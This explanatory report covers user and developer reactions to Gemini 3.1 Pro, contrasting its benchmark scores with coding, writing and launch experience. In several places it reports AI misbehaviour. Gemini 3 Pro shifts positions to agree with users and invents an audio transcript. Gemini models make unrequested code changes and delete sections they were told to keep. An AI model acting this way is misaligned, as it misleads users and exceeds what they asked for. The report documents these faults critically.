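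The longest loop reported in these forums lasted 12 hours. In *Gemini 3.1 PRO gets stuck*, an engineer using Cursor said Claude Opus 4.7 had completed about 20 of 27 tasks when it became congested. The engineer switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 800,000 tokens already in the context, and left the laptop at the office overnight. Cursor was in plan mode, which lets an agent plan but not edit. Gemini made a plan and requested a mode switch. Nobody was there to approve it, so the request timed out, and Gemini went back to planning and requested the switch again.

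Cursor and the engineer deserve some of the blame, since either could have stopped after the third refusal, and the engineer had left the wrong mode on. But a competent agent would have detected that it was making no progress. The amount of text may also have contributed, since the model did badly at finding passages among a million tokens in Google's own test.

Petr Baudis considered using the model in software that other people rely on. He listed quirks that he said were usual for Gemini: sloppy language, empty responses, some 10,000 tokens of the word "Done" repeated on new lines, and outbursts of existential dread. Ten thousand wasted tokens cost only 12 cents, but a program can't use a reply like that, so its developer has to write extra code to detect such replies and try again. Baudis was disappointed because he wanted to use the model, which was cheaper than Sonnet and, in his view,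 the most intelligent available.

A user of Antigravity reported nearly the same repetition of "Done" to Google. In *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, the model displayed its internal reasoning and then, instead of giving its answer, printed "Done", "Outputting…", "Yes" and similar phrases for hundreds of lines. The user guessed that it was failing to recognise where its reasoning should end and its reply begin. Two independent reports of such an odd symptom are more convincing than a dozen complaints that a model is bad, although neither report shows how often it happened.

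### Saying little about what it had done

Hacker News user spankalee wrote that in Copilot, Claude alternated between reasoning and short messages to the user, while Gemini 3 Pro did nearly everything in its reasoning and then changed something without saying what. The visible reasoning didn't help, because it consisted of lines such as "I'm now completely immersed in the problem". Another user pointed out that people see only a summary of the reasoning, written by a much smaller model. The empty phrases may therefore come from the summary rather than Gemini's actual reasoning, but either way they don't tell the developer what Gemini did.

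The new model did not fix this for everyone. The user who started the thread *You are not a serious company* on Google's forum wrote that 3.1's visible reasoning was still "pure BusinessSpeak" and suspected Google of hiding the real reasoning. During a half-hour job, this reasoning is a developer's main chance to notice before the end that the agent has misunderstood the request.

Users could not switch the reasoning off, either. *Gemini 3.1 Pro + Antigravity* called this the worst design decision of all. Its author, who had used Gemini every day since late 2025 to write business software, accepted that the benchmark gains were real but found the model less usable than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just withdrawn. The complaint carries some weight because it comes from a regular Gemini user rather than someone already attached to Claude. On Hacker News, jbellis also regretted that Gemini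 3.1 Pro had no setting for minimal reasoning. He wrote that Opus 4.6 ran three to five times faster with its reasoning turned off and lost only a little intelligence.

### What developers thought was better

Cortesi and Berger disagreed about how good the model was but agreed that it called tools better than earlier Geminis. A Cursor user timed it by repeating a refactoring job, which reorganises code without changing what the code does. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 2 minutes, compared with about 4.5 for the older Gemini, though Sonnet and Codex were still faster. It produced clean code and followed the project's written rules. It also added an error handler, apparently without being asked, which the user did not find strange.

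Several people praised the model for finding bugs. Schulz, who had complained that it started coding too soon, said it found the bugs in his data pipeline quickly. A Cursor user who was working on an unfamiliar telecoms system gave it a detailed question and got back a list of ten issues. Fixing the first one solved a problem that had bothered the user for more than a month. (This was the same user who called the model lazy when it had to find the relevant files by itself.)

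On Hacker News, sheepscreek reported that Gemini had fixed a race condition in one attempt after Opus 4.6 had failed three times. Race conditions are bugs that appear only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order, and they are notoriously hard to track down. Sheepscreek later added that Gemini, while fixing another crash, had accidentally deleted a line and cut off the rest of a list of data. Gemini traced the missing data to its own mistake, but sheepscreek thought the error completely avoidable because it came from careless text replacement, not a lack of knowledge.

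In all three cases, the model had to diagnose a problem the developer had already noticed. That is valuable, but it is different from carrying out a long job unsupervised. A few reports describe success at that too. One developer gave the model a difficult task with a strict sequence of steps and let it code on its own for about an hour, and it followed the steps perfectly. This surprised the developer, because models usually strayed from complex workflows unless a separate program enforced the steps. WarmWash, who switched between Gemini and Opus 4.6 in Antigravity, saw little difference between them and was puzzled that so many people thought Gemini was awful.

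These successes fit the model's good result in METR's tests. Clear instructions may be the common factor, since METR's tasks have them and so did the hour-long job with the strict sequence of steps. Many of the complaints come from people who expected the model to find the right files, or know what to leave alone, without being told.

### Faults of the launch

Some of the early complaints were about access to the model rather than its coding ability. Berger wrote that Google had "really messed up the roll-out". For the first days, most people could do little more than ask single questions in the Gemini app, because longer sessions kept hitting rate limits and errors in the API, the connection through which other programs use the model. An agent that makes fifty calls to the model is much more likely to encounter an error than a person who asks one question. If one call in a hundred fails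 and the harness does not retry, a fifty-call job has about a 60% chance of finishing.

Cursor users had similar trouble. One could not connect to Gemini 3.1 Pro and posted a log in which the connection dropped twice after the single word "test", before the model could answer. It later started to work but often needed several attempts. Other models worked normally, so the fault probably lay with Google's service or Cursor's link to it.

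Users of Google's own Antigravity had a worse start. In *Gemini 3 Deprecated Before 3.1 Is Fully Rolled Out Across Devices*, a user named tensedLad complained that Google had removed the old model before the new one reached everyone. Those who could use the top models exhausted their quota in one proper session and had to fall back on Gemini Flash. A reply told tensedLad to download the newest version of Antigravity. *You are not a serious company* describes a case where the automatic updater did not find that version. The user installed it by hand, waited five minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro without getting any output, then tried to go back to Gemini 3 Pro and found that it was no longer available. A Product Hunt commenter had no update to install and could not use the old model either.

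Gemini CLI, which typebulb called flaky, had problems of its own that lasted well beyond the launch. In May, a developer writing as davep (2026), in *When Gemini CLI gets stuck*, described another evening when the program hung while displaying "Thinking...". He cancelled the request, selected Gemini 3.1 Pro by hand instead of letting the program choose a model, and asked it to carry on. It finished the job, although it seemed to use up his quota faster. The program, the model it had chosen automatically or an overloaded server may have caused the hang, and restarting the request without changing models might have been enough to fix it.

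The launch faults made first impressions worse than the model deserved, but they do not explain all of the complaints. Cortesi's account does not suggest that he spent his five hours fighting connection errors. The overnight loop happened well after the launch, when Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7. People using Cursor and Antigravity could run Claude in the same program, so the harness alone cannot explain why so many of them preferred Claude.

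### "The lowest priority of the 3 models"

A user called Dusto told Mowshowitz that Gemini was "just the lowest priority of the 3 models sadly". Dusto had not found time to try it properly, was still working with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and saw no reason to give Gemini higher priority unless it was a huge improvement on agentic tasks. Dusto's past experience with Gemini had not been great. Mowshowitz reasonably counted this as a form of negative feedback, but it doesn't show how the model performed.

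A developer who already uses Claude Code or Codex has written instructions for it, connected it to the right tools and learned which of its mistakes to watch for. Switching means doing much of that again, so a new model has to be better than the current one to be worth the effort. Finding out whether it is better takes several hours of real work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models in the same month, and few people had time to test each one that way.

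Antigravity made the comparison especially easy because it offered Opus 4.6 in the same menu as Google's models. One user on Google's forum thought Gemini was "actually pretty good in a lot of cases" but compared poorly with Opus. This user gave Gemini small fixes and, after reaching the Opus usage limit, usually waited for it to reset rather than switch to Gemini.

Google's lower price did not change many minds. Hacker News user sdeiley, who works at Google, protested that people were treating Gemini as dead weight although it cost half as much as Opus. Others answered that their time was worth more than the tokens. The arithmetic supports them, at least for a single developer. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token document and a 2,000-token reply, Gemini saves 5.6 cents. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, one extra minute spent correcting the model cancels the savings from about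 18 such exchanges. The lower price would matter more to a company that sends millions of requests without a person checking each one, provided that the replies were reliable enough.

Many of these developers still saw Gemini as useful for a second opinion. The Cursor user who found its tool calls unreliable thought it worth trying on a self-contained question when Sonnet was stuck. After the race condition, sheepscreek planned to use Gemini for research and general knowledge and let Opus or Sonnet finish the work. Another Hacker News user, sigmoid10, was already using Opus 4.6 to explore a codebase, GPT-5.3-Codex to write the code and Gemini to solve single hard problems in science or mathematics.

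## What did people report about single questions, documents and conversation?

Like Sigmoid10, other users saved Gemini for single hard problems. Most of the strongest praise Mowshowitz collected was for tasks finished in one reply, and much of it was about drawings.

### Drawings written as code

A model that writes an SVG drawing in one reply has to place every line without seeing the result. Willison's pelican on a bicycle took more than five minutes, and he was pleased that it had a leg on each side of the frame. A more detailed prompt produced a brown pelican with patterned feathers. His pelican test was well known by then, so other subjects are more informative. Jeff Dean, who leads Gemini at Google, posted a video with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a turtle doing tricks on a skateboard. Willison gave Google top marks for showing something its older models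 could not do.

Users who chose their own subjects had mixed results. On Hacker News, one got a good drawing of a unicorn playing on an Xbox. Another asked for a cross-section of the human heart for teaching, and the model failed even after several attempts with screenshots as feedback. A third found that drawings in PostScript, an older format, had improved much less than those in SVG.

Gemini also added unrequested details to its drawings, a habit that developers had complained about in its coding. The user embedding-shape, who disliked the unrequested changes to code, pointed out that Willison had asked for a pelican and a bicycle and had also received clouds, a sun and a hat. Extra details do no harm in a cartoon, and many people like them.

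Animation seems to have improved most. For TechRadar's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Gemini 3 Pro*, a reviewer asked both models for an SVG of a solar system with three orbiting planets. Gemini 3 Pro used Google's image generator to make a still picture with arrows showing movement, while 3.1 Pro wrote code that made the planets move. But one user in Mowshowitz's review was underwhelmed by a solar system simulation. Lukes recommended the model for complex abstract shapes but warned that a drawing could take six minutes.

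Some people were just as enthusiastic about interfaces, and one posted a design the model had produced in a single attempt. Mowshowitz wrote that he never knows whether to be impressed by this. On VoxelBench, which compares scenes that models build from three-dimensional blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1725 and GPT-5.2 was rated 1531. If the ratings follow the usual scale, Gemini should win about 75% of comparisons with GPT-5.2. Gemini did much better on VoxelBench than in Arena's coding ranking.

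### Hard questions

The most detailed praise for the model's mathematics came from a reader of Mowshowitz's review who gives every new model the same three problems. All three require postgraduate mathematics or are much easier with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 were the first models to solve the easiest one. On the second, Opus made false claims, needed strong hints and still had some inaccuracies in its final answer, whereas Gemini found a proof that the reader considered more general and elegant than their own. On the third, Opus made no progress. Gemini had the first important idea, then went wrong, and needed a lot of help to reach a correct solution.

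The reader also found Gemini's mathematics easier to check. Opus tended to cite advanced theorems vaguely, while Gemini used elementary steps, which made mistakes easy to locate. The comparison covered only three problems, and a Reddit comment sketching the second solution may have been in the training data. The reader compared Gemini closely only with Opus. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 had solved far more problems than Gemini.

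Schulz thought Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at brainstorming but weaker than Claude and ChatGPT in theoretical physics, with "lots of weird caveats" in string theory and quantum field theory. Yet it had the highest score on CritPt, the set of research problems written by physicists. Schulz used the model in the Gemini app, where he may have been asking for explanations more than for solutions with a definite answer.

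Other tests were easier. In TechRadar's comparison, the reviewer described a world where liquids fall upwards and asked where coffee would land if someone standing on the ceiling tilted the cup. Gemini 3 Pro answered that it would land on the floor, while 3.1 Pro correctly answered that it would pool on the ceiling around the person's shoes. A Hacker News user asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 200 feet away. Gemini replied that the car has to come too, and it also answered correctly when the user replaced the car with an elephant and the car wash with a creek. But others replied that Gemini 3 Pro already got the car question right, as did an OpenAI model that was more than six months old and free to download.

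Medo42, who gives new models a few quick tests without tools, saw only a slight overall improvement over Gemini 3 Pro. The new model made one mistake in a coding task and corrected it when given the chance. It produced the best transcript of a Scrabble board that Medo42 had seen, with two tiles out of place. Another user in Mowshowitz's review noticed no change, but wondered whether the questions had been hard enough.

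### Handwriting and long texts

Medo42 found the new model as good at reading handwriting as Gemini 3 Pro, which was already very good at it. The historians Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy had tested Gemini 3 Pro on 50 English-language letters, legal papers and other handwritten documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, and reported the results in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. Humphries later told a reader that 3.1 was slightly worse on the same material. By his strictest count, with reasoning at its lowest setting, it got 2.30% of characters and 5.59% of words wrong. When he left out ambiguous capitals and punctuation, the figures fell to 0.85% and 1.91%. These error rates are still very low, but the model's large gains on reasoning tests were not matched by any gain in reading old handwriting.

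Gemini 3.1 Pro had more trouble with harder manuscripts. One of Humphries's readers found that it struggled badly with difficult Dutch and Portuguese handwriting. The GDELT Project's *Gemini For Museums* used it together with a newer, cheaper model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to read handwritten notes in a book from 1539. The models deciphered one passage completely but gave only possible readings of another.

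People disagreed about long texts, partly because they wanted different things. Leo Abstract, in Mowshowitz's review, did not find the model noticeably smarter but thought it handled large texts better as input. A user in *Serious Regression in Output Capability from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro* complained about the length of the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro had easily produced 64,000 tokens of translation in one reply, and the user thought later models were worse. A third person, in the forum thread *Where did Gemini 3 Pro go?*, had been using Gemini 3 Pro to summarise long transcripts and found the new model's summaries "very stiff and uncreative".

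### Gemini inside other programs

Many requests to language models come from programs that repeat a task thousands of times, such as describing photos or sorting pages. The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan uses models this way. In *Maybe the G in AGI stands for Gemini* (2026), he called the Gemini models his favourites for their speed, price and versatility, especially with images. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were tuning their models heavily for coding agents while Google kept refining a more general intelligence.

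Someone could prefer Gemini for Sloan's reasons without disputing the complaints about coding. One Hacker News user had an app that asks Gemini to recommend restaurants, but built it with Opus because they found Gemini not good enough at coding. Neither Sloan nor this user was writing specifically about 3.1 Pro. Sloan posted on the day Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model made for speed, and praised the whole Gemini family.

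Early reports on 3.1 Pro from people running such programs were negative. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a customer on one of Google's higher usage tiers reported getting nothing but "unavailable" errors for days. Another said its batch requests, which let a customer submit many jobs at once and collect the results later, never finished.

### "Very boring"

Complaints about the model's character began on launch day. TechRadar's *Google just upgraded Gemini again* (2026) quotes a user who accepted that reasoning and coding had improved but thought the model's "soul" had shrunk, meaning its empathy, emotional depth and creative flexibility. The user wrote that the new model felt like a step back for people who rely on Gemini for daily emotional support. TechRadar's AI editor, who had tested the new model briefly, noticed no such loss and thought it was too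 early to judge. The complaints reminded him of those made when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

Similar complaints followed on Google's developer forum. One person called 3.1 "very boring". Another, who writes scenarios, found it much worse than Gemini 3 Pro at humour. A Japanese user said it performed very poorly in Japanese and pointed to a lower score on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence. The longest complaint, *Google Is Actively Downgrading Its Own Best Model*, described 3.1 as "tighter, drier, more constrained" in long stories and romantic dialogue.

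Fewer people made these complaints than the number of posts suggests. A long message comparing the two models to a pair of dancers appears word for word in two threads, so one person probably wrote both posts. The message is milder than the protest above it. Its writer tried the models side by side, preferred 3.0 for opening a scene and setting the mood and 3.1 for developing an existing scene, and wanted to keep both.

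Other people liked the new model's manner. One user told Mowshowitz's readers that they might switch to Gemini because they disliked the personality of Opus 4.6. TechRadar's reviewer asked both Gemini models to play the chief operating officer of a supervillain building a base inside an iceberg. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a dry list that left out the melting ice. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in character, planned for the melting, and proposed heating a sauna for the minions with waste heat from the servers. The forum's storytellers reported the opposite, but they were writing for hours, while TechRadar's test was one short, comic prompt.

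The most careful account of writing fiction with the model is *Feedback*, by a user who had written long collaborative stories with Gemini since August 2024. The user found 3.0 unusable and 3.1 "significantly better". In 3.0, stories rushed to a happy ending in the first reply. 3.1 built up tension, let characters change slowly and made better use of the notes describing them. But the user still missed the wit of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many of the faults they listed have little to do with personality. In one story, three nights passed and the model still treated the scene as the first day. Characters knew things nobody had told them. Beyond about 50,000 tokens, the prose filled up with pairs of adjectives ("slick, wet grass"), and instructions didn't stop it. The user eventually went back to 2.5.

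A commenter under Mowshowitz's review reported problems when asking the model about itself in the Gemini app, which offered two replies to choose between. One did not treat the model as the subject of the question. The other firmly denied that it had any experiences and did not recognise that it was version 3.1. The version error means little, because the model's training data ended in January 2025, long before its release. More seriously, the model later returned to arguments it had already conceded were untrue. The commenter doubted that Google's training produced "sanity or coherency".

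Further training may explain some of these opposing reactions, because it could make a model seem steadier to one person and duller to another. Kromem, another user in the review, had found Gemini 3 Pro rather close to a raw model, one that has learned to continue text but has had little training as an assistant. Kromem expected further training to make it more cohesive and thought that it had in 3.1. Google has not published enough about the changes to confirm this explanation.

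### The removal of Gemini 3 Pro

People who preferred the older model soon lost access to it. In the Gemini app, the "Pro" option switched to 3.1 on launch day. Developers could still choose Gemini 3 Pro Preview until Google shut it down on 9 March, 111 days after its release and 18 days after the release of 3.1. Some programs changed models earlier, because on 6 March Google redirected the name that developers use to request the latest Pro model.

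In its notice, Google said it was continuing to make significant improvements and encouraged customers to migrate, but the replacement did not yet work for several of them. The user in *Gemini 3.1 Pro migration problems* had been developing an application without trouble under the old model, and now waited 20 minutes for each change before getting a timeout error. On the day of the shutdown, *They removed Gemini 3 pro* reported waits of up to seven minutes for a simple answer and asked why Google was removing the model that worked.

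Sloan, who liked Gemini, called the shutdown "annoying and irresponsible". He wrote that a new model may be worse in subtle ways that nobody can predict, even if it scores higher on many benchmarks. The stiffer summaries and slightly less accurate transcriptions are examples. People who depend on something the new model does worse can usually keep using the old one, but after March those who preferred 3.0 could not. Google was still serving the 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, so the fiction writer could go back to 2.5 Pro.

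This made the reaction angrier. It also affects how much weight the complaints deserve, because a shutdown notice attracts replies from people who are about to lose the old model, while those happy with the replacement have little reason to write. Users had complained about Gemini 3 Pro too. An earlier thread on the same forum, titled "Gemini 3.0 is a major downgrade", drew 25 replies, several times as many as the main threads protesting against its removal.

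### One answer or many steps

Lukes, typebulb and Baudis praised the model's single answers in the same posts where they criticised its behaviour in longer work or in software. A general dislike of Google does not easily explain this mix of praise and criticism. Eyal Rozenman suggested using Gemini as an "oracle" that a developer consults on a hard question while another model does the work. The fiction writer's account is also consistent with a weakness in longer work, since the adjectives and the lost days were faults that built up over a long session.

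Some reports didn't fit this pattern. The heart diagram and the dull transcript summaries were single tasks that went badly, and the developer who let Gemini code alone for an hour was delighted with it. The launch faults may also have exaggerated the contrast. They made longer work difficult in the first days, so the earliest praise was bound to be about single answers.

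## Had earlier Gemini models, or other companies' models, met the same complaint?

Mowshowitz had used much the same phrase about two earlier Gemini models, and he recommended both. In March 2025, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* ("state of the art"), he called Gemini 2.5 Pro the best choice for reasoning but warned that "it's still Gemini", meaning that it was censorious, not very friendly and unwilling to take a stand. In November he wrote that Gemini 3 Pro was "very much a Gemini model", and made it his default for most things other than coding.

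### Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, users mostly agreed with the benchmarks. On launch day, the AI research newsletter Interconnects said in *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* that the model felt like the biggest jump in evaluation scores in quite some time. It led Arena with 1437 points to 1406 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. At that gap, voters should prefer Gemini to GPT-4o about 54% of the time.

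Mowshowitz had never seen feedback in a reaction thread as positive as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several people told him it was the first model to manage some task that all the others had failed. Eleanor Berger, who was lukewarm about 3.1 Pro's coding a year later, called 2.5 Pro an amazing coder and could not stop using it. Someone else liked it but found it "kind of dry like other Gemini models".

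The same complaint had appeared by June 2025, when Google released an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored about 25 points higher on Arena. In the Hacker News thread *Gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05* (2025), a user called johnfn wrote that they were starting to doubt the leaderboards. They had used both Gemini and Claude Opus 4 on difficult TypeScript programming problems for a couple of weeks, and said Gemini went in circles or gave up on problems that Opus solved easily. They must have been using mainly the previous version of Gemini, since the update had only just come out. A month earlier, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), another developer had praised the 2.5 models for inventing fewer non-existent programming functions than any other model they had tried.

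Some users who liked Gemini 2.5 Pro at first disliked its later versions. The user who started *Gemini 2.5 Pro is disappointing* on Google's forum remembered the March version barely hallucinating, and complained that the model had since made blatant mistakes with confidence. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro's stable release doesn't feel like a finished product*, another user thought the June version's only real improvement was more natural prose. Nine months before Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro, customers were already complaining that the company had replaced a good model with a worse one.

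### Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro put Google at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for the first time. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) placed the model three points ahead of GPT-5.1 and first on five of the index's ten tests. It also reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, was 26%.

For Mowshowitz, that rate explained much of what users were telling him. He titled his review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, which was the model's description of itself in a conversation where it kept changing its position to agree with the user. The complaint was now more serious than that Gemini models were dull to talk to. Mowshowitz thought the model was the most likely to give a right answer, but it sometimes answered a different question from the one he asked, or left out facts that didn't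 fit a neat story. When it had no answer, it made one up. One user asked for a transcript of an audio file and got an entirely invented conversation. The model later said that it could not read audio files.

The best evidence in the review comes from Elicit, a company whose software answers questions about scientific papers. On its internal test, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 95% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for Elicit's existing system. However, 6% of the time it wrongly reported that a paper did not contain the answer, a mistake the existing system never made. When asked about a treatment for septic shock on which two major trials disagree, Gemini mentioned both trials but didn't explain why they differed. Despite its higher score, Elicit could therefore consider the model worse for its customers, who need complete answers.

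The model also had trouble with the date. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, could not convince it that the year was 2025. It dismissed his news articles and pictures as fakes until he turned on its web search. Karpathy still thought it could become a model he would use every day.

Others were more enthusiastic. After 24 hours of testing, the technology publication Every called Gemini 3 Pro reliable, fast and surprisingly funny, though prone to overreaching (*Vibe Check*, 2025). Dominik Lukes wrote, as praise, that it felt "very much like a Gemini". He thought it had caught up with Claude 4.5 at working on its own through many steps, though he later found 3.1 Pro too hasty for such work. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro was barely ahead of GPT-5.1 after one attempt but almost ten percentage points ahead after five, because it made better use of feedback.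 This is evidence against the idea that Gemini models are only good at single answers.

Opinions of Gemini 3 Pro's coding varied widely. In *Gemini 3.0 is a major downgrade*, a user described asking 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro to delete one section of a file and leave alone another that mentioned a similar name. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at once, but Gemini 3 Pro deleted both sections five times in a row.

### OpenAI, the Chinese companies and Anthropic

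OpenAI faced a louder protest in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users missed the older model's warmth that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Like the storytellers who would lose Gemini 3 Pro, they wanted back a model whose manner they liked, even though its replacement had better test results.

GPT-5 also came in several versions, and ChatGPT chose automatically between a quick one and one that reasoned longer. In *AI #129*, Mowshowitz considered the two strongest versions clear upgrades but found the basic one "less obviously an upgrade". A user whose questions mostly went to the basic version could reasonably wonder why GPT-5's scores were so high.

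A common claim about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, is that they do better on benchmarks than in actual use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best of them had almost caught up with American models on benchmarks, but it also warned of growing doubts about the benchmarks' reliability. A comparison in *APTBench* (2025) fits the claim. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest score on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores.

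But the same paper places two other Chinese models, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5, in the top tier on SWE-Bench Verified. In February 2026, GLM-5 scored seven points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index but above it on GDPval-AA, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts.

Users of downloadable models seem to have had more pressing concerns than benchmark scores. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 Hugging Face discussions of 38 such models, Chinese and Western. Some users could not reproduce the published benchmark results, but only 12 discussions concerned benchmarks. More than a hundred were about getting access to a model, and more than a hundred were about getting it to run.

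Claude had the opposite reputation, for being better than its scores. Mowshowitz thought Arena badly underrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered "a monster for coding". The model led Arena's separate ranking for web development. Even after making Gemini 3 Pro his default, he preferred Claude Sonnet for any job he knew it could do, because he found it more pleasant and trustworthy.

The low rankings may have been partly fair. The essay *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more capable than its predecessor but worse at general reasoning, perhaps because Anthropic was concentrating on coding. The essay concedes that the decline might be noise. If the decline was real, Claude deserved a lower score on a general index, though programmers still had good reason to prefer it.

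### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns of this kind in the scores themselves. The scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well in one column usually do well in the others, so a single weighted average of the columns can reproduce much of the table. Principal component analysis finds the weights that capture as much of the variation between models as possible, then finds a second set, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains.

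The first average accounted for about half of the variation in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI called it general capability because every benchmark counted positively towards it and the main ones had fairly similar weights. The next pattern gave positive weights to tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to understanding video and solving the hardest mathematics problems. A colleague of the author looked at it and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this "Claudiness" were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Any Gemini models in the data fell between these two groups.

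Claudiness was much less important than general capability. Epoch AI's text gives no percentage for it and calls it only borderline significant, meaning that random numbers could produce a pattern nearly as large. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions, using the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. With each benchmark weighted equally, general capability accounted for 79% of the variation and the next pattern for about 8%, which is less than random data of the same size can produce.

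The percentages depend heavily on which tests and models are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation to one factor, using ten benchmarks and 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90% from five benchmarks and 19 models. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% to 64% after models trained to reason step by step arrived, but had only four models from that later period.

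Comparing models from different years also makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are. A model from 2023 is worse than one from 2026 at almost everything, so a table that includes both will show strong agreement between tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* includes this warning and reports a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. When Zhu adjusted for release dates, the general factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample is too small to rule out chance.

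In February 2026, users could choose among Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which had all come out within about ten weeks and scored within six points of each other on Artificial Analysis's index. With general capability so similar, other differences were bound to matter more.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tries to split general capability into four abilities, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. ARC-AGI-2, the test Google advertised, falls under puzzles, while SWE-Bench Pro falls under agentic tasks. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the paper settled on these four abilities only after adding assumptions, such as that new models usually improve on their predecessors.

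*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, which its author describes as a rough experiment, groups GDPval, APEX-Agents, SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench with chess puzzles. A general weakness at practical work therefore cannot explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's contrasting results on GDPval and APEX-Agents.

This doesn't explain why the scores rise together. According to Epoch AI, models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or companies may be paying to train each skill separately. The method also can't detect a habit that no benchmark penalises, such as a model tidying up code it wasn't asked to change.

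For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues looked for such habits directly in 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models, and adjusted for the task and the harness. They found six stable traits, so people who say they can recognise a model by how it works may well be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was among the models that most consistently stated a plan before acting. Gemini had no such clear pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the models least likely to analyse what it had just seen before taking its next step, which resembles the complaints about haste. Gemini 3 Pro stood out only for using many words like "never" and "always", which was the smallest and least stable of the six traits.

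### Was it a Gemini problem?

Scores and user experience can differ on any leaderboard, because its makers choose which tests to average and each user needs something different. Training choices affect which users are disappointed. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, so its models suited programmers better than an average of exams and puzzles could show. Sloan preferred Google's more general approach.

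Users complained about unwanted edits, confidently stated fabrications and a stiff manner in both Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. But these faults cannot fully explain the cool reception in February. Mowshowitz made Gemini 3 Pro his default despite considering hallucination its central problem, yet he hardly used 3.1 Pro, which hallucinated much less. Competing models had also improved. In November he was comparing Gemini with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and by the time he reviewed 3.1 Pro he could use Opus 4.6.

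## Why can a model score highly and still be hard to work with?

On SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only one problem fewer than Opus 4.6, yet many developers who could choose between them preferred Opus. Part of the reason may be that the benchmark only checks whether the code passes the project's tests, while a developer who has to maintain the code will also read it.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

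METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real requests from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be added to the project without more work.

Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the whole job had originally taken.

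This was a small study, and both projects have unusually high standards. The researchers also judged the code themselves instead of asking the people who run the projects. A commenter under *METR Research Update* on the forum LessWrong wanted the experiment repeated with another model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted when it wrote code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addressed most of these objections. Four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three of the projects in SWE-Bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as full marks. A model with an approval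 rate of 34% would therefore score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

The study included no Gemini models. A gap between test results and reviewers' judgments can explain why people preferred Opus to Gemini only if it is wider for some models than for others, and the study has some evidence that it is. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar numbers of changes that passed the tests (61, 60 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in code quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 could differ in the same way, which would fit Eleanor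 Berger's remark about Gemini's weird taste in code.

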